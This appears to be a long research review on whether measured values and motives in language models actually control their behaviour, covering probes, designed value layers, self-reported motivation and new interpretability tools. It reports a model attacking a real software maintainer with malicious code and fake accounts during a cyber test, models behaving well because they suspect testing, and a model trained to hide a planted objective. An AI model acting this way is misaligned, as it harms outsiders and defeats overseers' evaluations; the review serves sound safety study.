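Han's own method for extracting a direction did better on this last point. Li and colleagues tried it on the trained model and found that the direction kept 75% of its power between warned and unwarned runs, up from 22% before training. But the direction carried over only when they read the activations at the end of the prompt, not when they read them at the move itself. A readout's validity can therefore depend even on which token is read.

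These results come from one training run. In a second run, Li and colleagues used the settings in the appendix of Han's paper, which differ from those in the released code, and the model changed much less. In the version of the maze that reports only coordinates, the direction's contribution to predicting future points was 9% in this run, compared with 38% in the main one. The link between the direction and reward seems to depend on how the training goes.

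The design also leaves out the most obvious test of wanting, which is whether the model acts to get the ice cream or avoid the cupcake. It can do neither, because the wind is unavoidable. Its moves after a warning show that it reacts to news, but not that it is trying to obtain or avoid anything. A more direct experiment would put the ice cream and the cupcake within reach of the trained model and remove the direction. If the model still headed for the ice cream, something other than the direction must make it seek rewards.

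### Representing a value and holding it

The same question arises for human values such as equality or courage. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten of these values on six open models. The training texts discussed each value in the abstract, and GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect the values in stories that need not name them. For example, the probe for curiosity should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary.

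In all six models, each probe responded more strongly to texts about its value than to texts about the other values. This is good convergent and discriminant evidence that the models represent each value as a concept that connects abstract discussion with concrete events.

A value signal inside a model is no evidence that the model holds that value. A judge can recognise greed in a defendant without being greedy, and a model has to represent greed to follow a novel about a miser. A high reading on a probe for equality may only mean that the text is about equality.

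Steering comes a little closer to measuring what a system wants. When Zhang and colleagues added a value's direction, models became more likely to see that value in a story and, when a story offered two actions, more likely to choose the one that expressed it. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. But an idea can influence a choice just by being prominent. Someone who has spent an hour reading about courage may pick the braver of two options without having become braver.

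Steering did not change how the models judged abstract descriptions of a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models already judged nearly all of these descriptions clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, which left little room for steering to change the answer. The researchers had excluded such clear-cut cases from the stories.

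Researchers could test whether a probe detects a concept or a commitment by giving the same story to two characters who have the same understanding of equality, one who favours it and one who despises it. A probe for the concept should give the same reading for both characters, while a probe for the commitment should give different readings. Gilg and colleagues came close to this test with Gemma's evil persona, which reversed the readout of their preference probe but not that of the probe on the text encoder.

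## Whether a designed value layer controls behaviour

Designers who build an explicit value layer decide what each number in it means, so they avoid some of the doubts about what a probe in a trained network measures. They still have to show that the numbers control what the system does. In the ten-stage design for CompanionAgent, program code would compare the scores and pick the action. The connection is looser in several recent agents, where code computes a motivational state, a template turns it into a sentence in a language model's prompt, and the model then selects the action.

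Suppose such an agent is playing a game and its partner cheats. The layer adds "trust is low" to the prompt, and the agent stops cooperating. The layer may have caused this, but the model could also have responded to the cheating in the game record. The words "trust is low" might also make a language model less cooperative regardless of what happened in the game. Researchers can test the first alternative by deleting the sentence. If the agent plays the same way, the layer isn't needed to produce the behaviour. To test the second, they can keep the sentence but copy the trust level from a different game. If that doesn't change how the agent plays, the wording may matter but the layer's calculations don't.

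### Six thermostats and a prisoner's dilemma

Gerpe's *The Pro-Action Operator* describes a layer of six linked subsystems that work like thermostats and are meant to help an agent decide when to act, wait, defer or pass a decision to someone else. A second component describes the subsystems' state in the language model's prompt, without directly telling the model what to do.

Gerpe tested the layer on models from three providers, using a benchmark of 920 test combinations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Agents with the full layer cooperated differently depending on the opponent. The difference was especially clear between Grim, which never cooperates again after a single defection,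 and opponents that reciprocate.

This is sensible play. Suppose the agent has just defected for the first time and ten rounds remain. Against Grim, it will earn 10 points by defecting every round and 0 by cooperating every round. Against an opponent that copies the agent's last move, constant defection also earns 10 points, but constant cooperation earns 0 + 9 × 3 = 27, because the opponent defects only in the first of the ten rounds.

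However, a language model could work this out from the moves alone, and its training data probably included a lot about the prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that a model can play sensibly with the layer attached, but not that it needs the layer to do so. Gerpe claims only that the approach is feasible, and leaves four questions to further studies with matched controls: whether the layer is necessary, whether its wording primes the model, whether it improves payoffs, and whether it works outside this game.

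Wording is an even bigger problem in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which gives simulated agents hormone levels. When an agent's cortisol passes a threshold, the simulation adds a statement to its prompt that it feels strong guilt, followed by "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake". If the agent then makes amends, it may simply be following a strong hint. A fairer test would show the same text to agents with low cortisol, or show the cortisol level without mentioning guilt.

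*Gubernaut* (2026) offers a better argument that a layer has some effect of its own. Its controller is ordinary code wrapped around a language model. It is meant to detect when a conversation turns hostile or the agent starts repeating itself, and such agents usually lack a separate component for this. The paper's clearest evidence that the controller is more than a fixed instruction is the way the agent recovers after a disturbance. This is reasonable to look for, because a fixed instruction can't change as a conversation calms down. But the language model reads the conversation too, and might recover by itself. Giving the model the controller's readings from another conversation would help show whether the controller contributes to the recovery.

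Controls for wording are not hard to run. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, models chose which potions to learn to brew. To check whether the theme explained their choices, the researchers replaced the important words with invented ones, such as "daxes" and "blickets". The models still chose differently from people. Designers of a value layer could rename "guilt" to "dax" and see whether the agent still made amends.

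### A household agent with seven weights

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, an agent that lives alone in a simulated home and decides for itself what to do. Its seven values are physiological security, environmental security, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Zhang and colleagues adapted them for domestic life from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. They left out power, for example, because the agent has no one to exercise it over.

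Each persona is a list of seven weights. The value of a series of actions is

total value = Σₜ (w · ΔVₜ)

where ΔVₜ lists how much step t adds to each of the seven values, and w lists how much the persona cares about each one. For example, suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 to stewardship and 3 to environmental security but takes 1 from hedonism, while playing a game adds 6 to hedonism and 2 to stimulation. With invented weights, two personas would value them like this:

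| Persona | Stewardship | Environmental security | Hedonism | Stimulation | Cleaning | Playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Hedonist | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

The gains are supposed to be objective, so two personas can agree on what each action achieves but disagree about what to do. The design is attractive to an inspector because the weights alone could explain the disagreement.

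But when ValuePlanner makes a decision, the seven weights go into a prompt, and a language model proposes a series of goals. A second call to the model criticises the proposal and looks for one with a higher total, but no code calculates that total. Conventional planning software then turns each goal into actions, such as walking to the sink, and rejects impossible goals. It doesn't check whether a goal suits the agent's persona. Only afterwards does a program put the weights into a formula, computing the score from gains that another language model has estimated.

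Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other agents in ten scenarios, which combined five personas with two starting conditions. ReAct chooses one goal at a time, Plan-and-Solve makes a single plan, and Reflexion repairs its plan after a failure. The version of D2A in this comparison generates several plans and picks one.

| Agent | Total value | Match with persona | Different kinds of action |
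|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner's higher total is weak evidence that a value layer controls behaviour, because all five agents had the same value descriptions and weights in their prompts. Planning explains the difference better. When Zhang and colleagues removed the critic, ValuePlanner's total fell to 12.42, close to Plan-and-Solve's, which uses nearly the same prompt. Two rounds of criticism raised it to 14.61, and four rounds to 17.08.

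The match with the persona is more relevant to control. A language model tried to infer from each agent's actions how its persona ranked the seven values. The score compares the inferred ranking with the real one, and would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In a simple version that counts all 21 pairs of values equally, getting 19 in the right order and 2 in the wrong order would score (19 − 2) / 21 ≈ 0.81. Zhang and colleagues weight some parts of the ranking more heavily, but the scores mean roughly the same thing.

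By this measure, ValuePlanner followed its persona no better than the simpler agents did. All the scores are high, but the model that guessed the ranking was instructed to ignore "the explicit weight table". If its prompt included that table, the weights may have influenced its guesses. The human judges' guesses are better evidence because the judges did not see the weights. They inferred the rankings from 16 ValuePlanner runs much more accurately than chance.

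The best evidence of control comes from changing the weights. From the same starting condition, a persona that favours pleasure chose leisure and one that favours stewardship chose cleaning. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the weight from one of these values to the other in steps of 0.1, the agent's gains shifted with it. In these runs only the numbers in the prompt changed, so the numbers, rather than the descriptions of the values, must have changed what the agent did.

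But nobody tested the model without the weights, so it is hard to tell how much it would have done anyway. A language model asked to live in a house may well eat when it is hungry and tidy up when there is a mess, even without them. Nobody tested swapped labels either. If a persona had a weight of 0.9 for "stewardship" but the prompt defined it as the pursuit of pleasure, the agent might follow the definition or the word's ordinary meaning. An inspector who relies on the designers' definitions would want to know which one it follows.

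Even if these tests gave good results, the weights would control behaviour as a written instruction does. Their effect would still depend on how the language model interpreted them, and values it acquired in training could affect that interpretation without appearing in the table.

### Asking a model what motivates it

A model that learns its values in training has no table of value weights to edit. Li, Wichers and colleagues shifted a small model's preferences by training it on explanations of the intended preferences, but the technique is not dependable. An inspector therefore can't assume that a model has the values its developers wrote down, and the obvious alternative is to ask the model about its values.

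*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 their motivation to do each of about 1,300 small tasks. When the models were asked again, their new ratings correlated with the first at 0.88 on average. They tended to rate coding tasks high and tedious ones, such as counting from one to a billion, low.

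The ratings also predicted choices. In separate sessions, the models had to choose which of two tasks to carry out, but the researchers stopped them before they began. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. The ratings predicted choices less well in some models. At the smallest effect that Nahum and colleagues report, a task rated 50 points higher than the other would be chosen about 69% of the time, assuming that two tasks with equal ratings are equally likely to be chosen.

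Effort and performance correlated more weakly with the ratings. Another language model graded the finished work, and the ratings given beforehand correlated at 0.33 with overall performance, 0.31 with apparent effort and 0.18 with the length of the answer. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. Ratings given afterwards correlated somewhat more strongly with performance, at 0.41, but by then the model could see its own answer.

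Some of this relationship may come from the tasks themselves. No chatbot can count to a billion in one reply, so a low rating followed by poor performance may show that the model can identify an impossible request. To address this, Nahum and colleagues placed the same motivational messages before different tasks, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward or a warning that the model's effort would make no difference.

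The encouraging messages reliably raised the models' ratings, but their effect on effort and performance varied from model to model. This makes the rating a problematic gauge, because it can rise while the work stays the same. Zhou and Ackerman similarly found that models wrote no better when success would fund an outcome they preferred. A message about losing money was a partial exception, raising ratings, effort and performance more than the promised reward did in four of the five models.

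The discouraging messages lowered ratings, effort and performance. A model that tried less may only have been following instructions, rather than acting on a drive, because the message about futility told it that "there is no point in trying hard".

The models' ratings also seem to reflect how people talk about motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to estimate how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do various tasks. Participants expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models reported high motivation for this, although they can't do the work. They were presumably trained on plenty of text about people who enjoy it, so the rating may be poor evidence about the model itself.

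Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation is a coherent construct that organises language models' behaviour, but they don't claim that it exists as an internal state. Their results support the construct fairly well for choices and less well for effort. They don't test whether a model acts on its stated values when those values get in the way of a task.

### A judgement that did not stop an attack

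A much harder test came by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

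In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI accepted that its test settings had helped make the behaviour possible.

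In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If it really took them to be simulated, it might have had a good rule against harming people and misapplied it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by changing the information available to the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues used compaction, in which a model summarises its work when a conversation grows too long and continues from the summary. They took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. One set of copies carried on with the task from there, while a simulator produced the results of their actions so that nothing reached the internet. Other copies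 answered questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its conduct. After about four additions, the model replied more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

This is a clear gap between stated values and behaviour. An inspector who relied on the answers would have predicted the opposite of what happened. A difference in training or information can't explain the gap, because both sets of copies came from the same model and had the same summary.

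The gap has at least two possible explanations. The model's judgement that harming strangers is wrong may have had no influence on what it did during the task. Or the judgement may have been able to influence its actions, but the model produced a rationalisation for why it did not apply. A direct question also draws more attention to the maintainer than a difficult task does, because the task focuses the model on finding a solution.

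There is evidence for both. The models that attacked reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use those assistants too.

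Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas carelessness alone should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they concede their evidence for this is indirect.

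If they are right, a model can hold a value sincerely, in that it applies the value whenever somebody asks, and still do what the value forbids. The drive to finish the task would influence the model's beliefs but not its stated values. Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate but similar incident at Anthropic, where the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

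When the researchers also added an instruction to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. They find those three runs worrying, but the comparison suggests that the model obeyed a written prohibition far more reliably than it inferred one from the facts. The model's values therefore failed to guide it in a case that no written rule covered, which is what values are supposed to do.

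Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested were similarly inconsistent, often continuing the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed at a cybersecurity exercise and could attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the reasons the models gave when they did not.

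| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

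GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work, so it may attack more as soon as attacks become easier. This would also help to explain why the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often. An inspector who counted only attacks would have credited GPT-5.5 with restraint that its reasoning does not show.

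The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently in a real exercise. Even so, the attacks were outside the limits it had been given.

Anthropic's later models look much better. Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted delivery, and its reasoning usually included the right considerations. Better training may have given the value more control over its behaviour. AISI has some general evidence that training methods have a large effect in this area. In an earlier analysis of its cyber tests, every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat more.

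The other explanation is that the newer models recognise when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Anthropic models did so far more often. After reading the transcripts of the replayed incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. They can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this.

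A model's stated reasons don't settle whether a designed value layer controls its behaviour. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has good reason to write that an attack would be harmful, and a model that cares about the maintainer would write the same thing. The two would behave differently only in a situation that gives no hint of a test, like the one Mythos 5 faced in July, when the maintainer was real.

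## Whether inspection would find a motive nobody was looking for

The probe for Gemma's preferences began with a list of choices, the emotion directions with 171 words, and the value neurons with a set of correct answers. In each case, researchers decided what to look for before they examined the model. A model could pass all these tests and still have a motive nobody had thought to test for. For instance, investigators inferred Mythos 5's apparent drive to finish its task only after it attacked a real project.

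### A known goal and a useless key

Inspection is easiest when the instructions state the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers wanted to know whether its activations contained a map of the grid, and whether its moves made sense given that map.

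Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple linear probe got 39.1% of cells right, while a small neural network got 75.7%. An inspector who looked only for linear directions in the activations would therefore have missed most of the map. Even the neural network marked several cells around the goal as the goal, though its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal.

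On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded from its activations, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Anyone who wanted to predict the model's moves would therefore have done slightly better by using the real grid and ignoring the activations. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map did worse because they reduced a blurry map to a single position for the goal and another for the agent.

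The map is more useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often moving towards the goal based on an inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Doing this in any single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect.

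The result most relevant to unknown motives came from a purely behavioural test. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

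The map probe could not have revealed this attraction, because "key" was not one of its five labels. The behavioural test did reveal it, but only because somebody thought to put a key in the grid.

### A planted objective

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a motive only if they know which motive is there, so they plant one and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

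The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that never took place. The study supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the automated judges that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some biases were innocuous, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on biases that this second stage had never rewarded. It had therefore learned a broader objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

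Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed.

Later researchers gave the job to AI agents. One of the agents' tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a small number of "features" from a large learned dictionary. People can label many of these features. The agents succeeded when the dictionary was learned from the same data as the hidden objective, but failed when it was learned from data without the invented documents. This is worrying because it suggests the tool may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

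### Putting activations into words

A dictionary can express only what is in it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Their method works like this:

1. The researchers take one activation from the model while it processes a text.
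2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reproduction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Nobody tells the verbalizer what to write about, so it can mention a motive that no auditor has thought of. The researchers score the result by how much of the variation between activations survives the trip through language:

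share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The description leaves out the rest of the activation, which could contain a motive.

A good score doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They concede that this introduces unknown biases. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated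 them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A bigger problem is that the verbalizer makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These rules of thumb come from claims that people can check against the text. Nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, so applying the rules to them is an assumption.

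Editing a description of a model's activations gives some evidence that what it describes affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. However, whether the model answers with an even number depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public interface.

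The best example of finding something unexpected is a fault in training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka, as if the model were fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and then found such examples. Probably nobody would have written a probe for this in advance. But the researchers already knew which conversations to examine because the answers were strange, and they would have no such lead for a motive that has not yet affected behaviour.

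### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their tool on a version of the model with the planted objective. Their auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no knowledge of the original exercise. It succeeded if its report established that the target model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models.

Agents with the new tool could win without seeing any training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read descriptions of it as an example of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

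This is progress, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had also learned the contents of the invented documents. Some of its remarks about reward models may come from its memory of those documents and not from the activation it was describing. Such remarks would still help an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence of what the activation contains.

The other reservation is that the result depended on where in the model the researchers applied the tool. They first applied it just before the midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they applied it two-thirds of the way through, as in their general evaluations, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier work might well have chosen the later position and missed the objective.

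The tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped explain behaviours they had already noticed.

### Planted and natural motives

A planted objective is easier to find in some ways than one that develops by itself, because it has a name and there are documents that describe it. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. A drive to finish tasks no matter what, picked up over millions of ordinary exercises, would have no such document behind it and might not even be a single motive. The attraction to the useless key was weak and intermittent, and an auditor who came across it in a long transcript would probably mistake it for clumsiness.

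Auditors in these exercises also know there is something to find. An auditor of a commercial model may be looking for a motive that isn't there, and has to decide when to stop.

Other differences make planted objectives harder to find than natural motives. Marks and his team trained their model to hide its objective, whereas models have had no training to hide many of their natural motives. For example, models that dislike tedious tasks openly avoid them when given a choice. A natural motive that affects many kinds of work should also leave more traces than one produced by a short period of special training. And if natural motives mostly come from familiar character types, as the persona theory predicts, auditors will at least have words to describe them.

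Tests on planted motives probably make the tools look better than they are. Nobody can confirm this by measuring how often the tools detect natural motives, because that requires knowing which motives the system has. People may not agree on that, since many goals can fit the same behaviour.

### Words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduces Anthropic's second tool of 2026, the Jacobian lens. The lens produces a simple list of words instead of sentences. These are the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, compares them to words on the tip of the model's tongue.

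The lens starts from a small nudge. If researchers change one number in a middle layer slightly, the numbers in the final layer change too, both at that token and at later ones. A table called a Jacobian records how much each final number changes for each number they nudge. The researchers compute such tables over a thousand prompts and average them:

J = average of (∂ final activations / ∂ current activations)

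They then multiply the current activations by J and use the model's last step to score every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from an effect specific to one prompt. In an invented example, strengthening one pattern raises the score of "trick" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on three prompts, while strengthening another changes it by 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The averages are 0.2 and 0, so the lens links only the first pattern to "trick", although the second had the largest effect on any single prompt.

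The researchers applied the lens to two models they had trained to misbehave. In one that tried to please biased reward models, the lens turned up the words "reward" and "bias". In one that tended to write malicious code, it turned up "secretly" and "trick". These examples are striking, but the researchers had planted both motives, and two successes do not show how often the lens would miss a motive or suggest one that isn't there.

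A training experiment provides better evidence that the words in the readout matter to behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared.

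The lens is a fixed calculation, so it cannot invent a story as the verbalizer can. But it handles only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. More importantly, it is designed to find what a model could put into words. With the patterns it finds suppressed, the model could still write fluently and do a lot of automatic processing. The mapping robot headed for any charger in view by reflex, and if a language model had a similar reflex, the lens might not detect it.

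In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy tables, which spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and learns a weight for each, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also computes the tables differently and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The tests don't show whether it is also better at finding a motive.

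### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model that suspects it is being tested can hide a bad motive by behaving well until the test ends. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, describes how this undermined Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a direction representing that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

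Auditors can easily notice a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model writes it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 did not write it down. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

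To measure this more generally, they picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the descriptions. If any description referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's responses contained no stated suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

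No one can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several differences were small enough to be chance. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also changed the measure in the expected direction.

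This is good evidence that the tool detects unspoken suspicion, but the percentages mean little on their own. A transcript counts if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so if a grader wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of transcripts with no real suspicion would still count.

The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response of thousands doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. If the tool can miss a suspicion while the model is writing it down, an auditor should not be reassured when it finds nothing. Auditors also can't simply have the tool describe every token, because at about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would require five million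 tokens of commentary.

The Jacobian lens separately supports the finding. During some safety tests, its readouts included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding patterns could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to verify whether such changes come from the model losing its awareness of being tested or from side effects of the intervention.

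Unspoken suspicion was a surprise in particular transcripts, but researchers already worried about it and wrote the grader to detect it. The verbalizer's descriptions can be about anything, so to find a motive nobody was looking for, someone still has to read thousands of them and notice that one matters.

### The turn towards practical uses

If researchers understood every mechanism in a model, they would not need to guess which motives to look for. Such complete understanding was roughly the field's goal for years, but two of its leading teams have moved away from it.

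Google DeepMind's team says it was disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and got better at reducing their reconstruction error, but could not work out what a given error meant or how low it had to be. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. The best method for suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

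The team now recommends choosing a task with a checkable answer, such as extracting a planted goal, and trying the simplest methods first. It still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and says it can't rule out that the more ambitious goals would succeed with more time.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a poorer guide to it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another is that incidents like the UK cybertesting case have created demand for investigators who can find out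 what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

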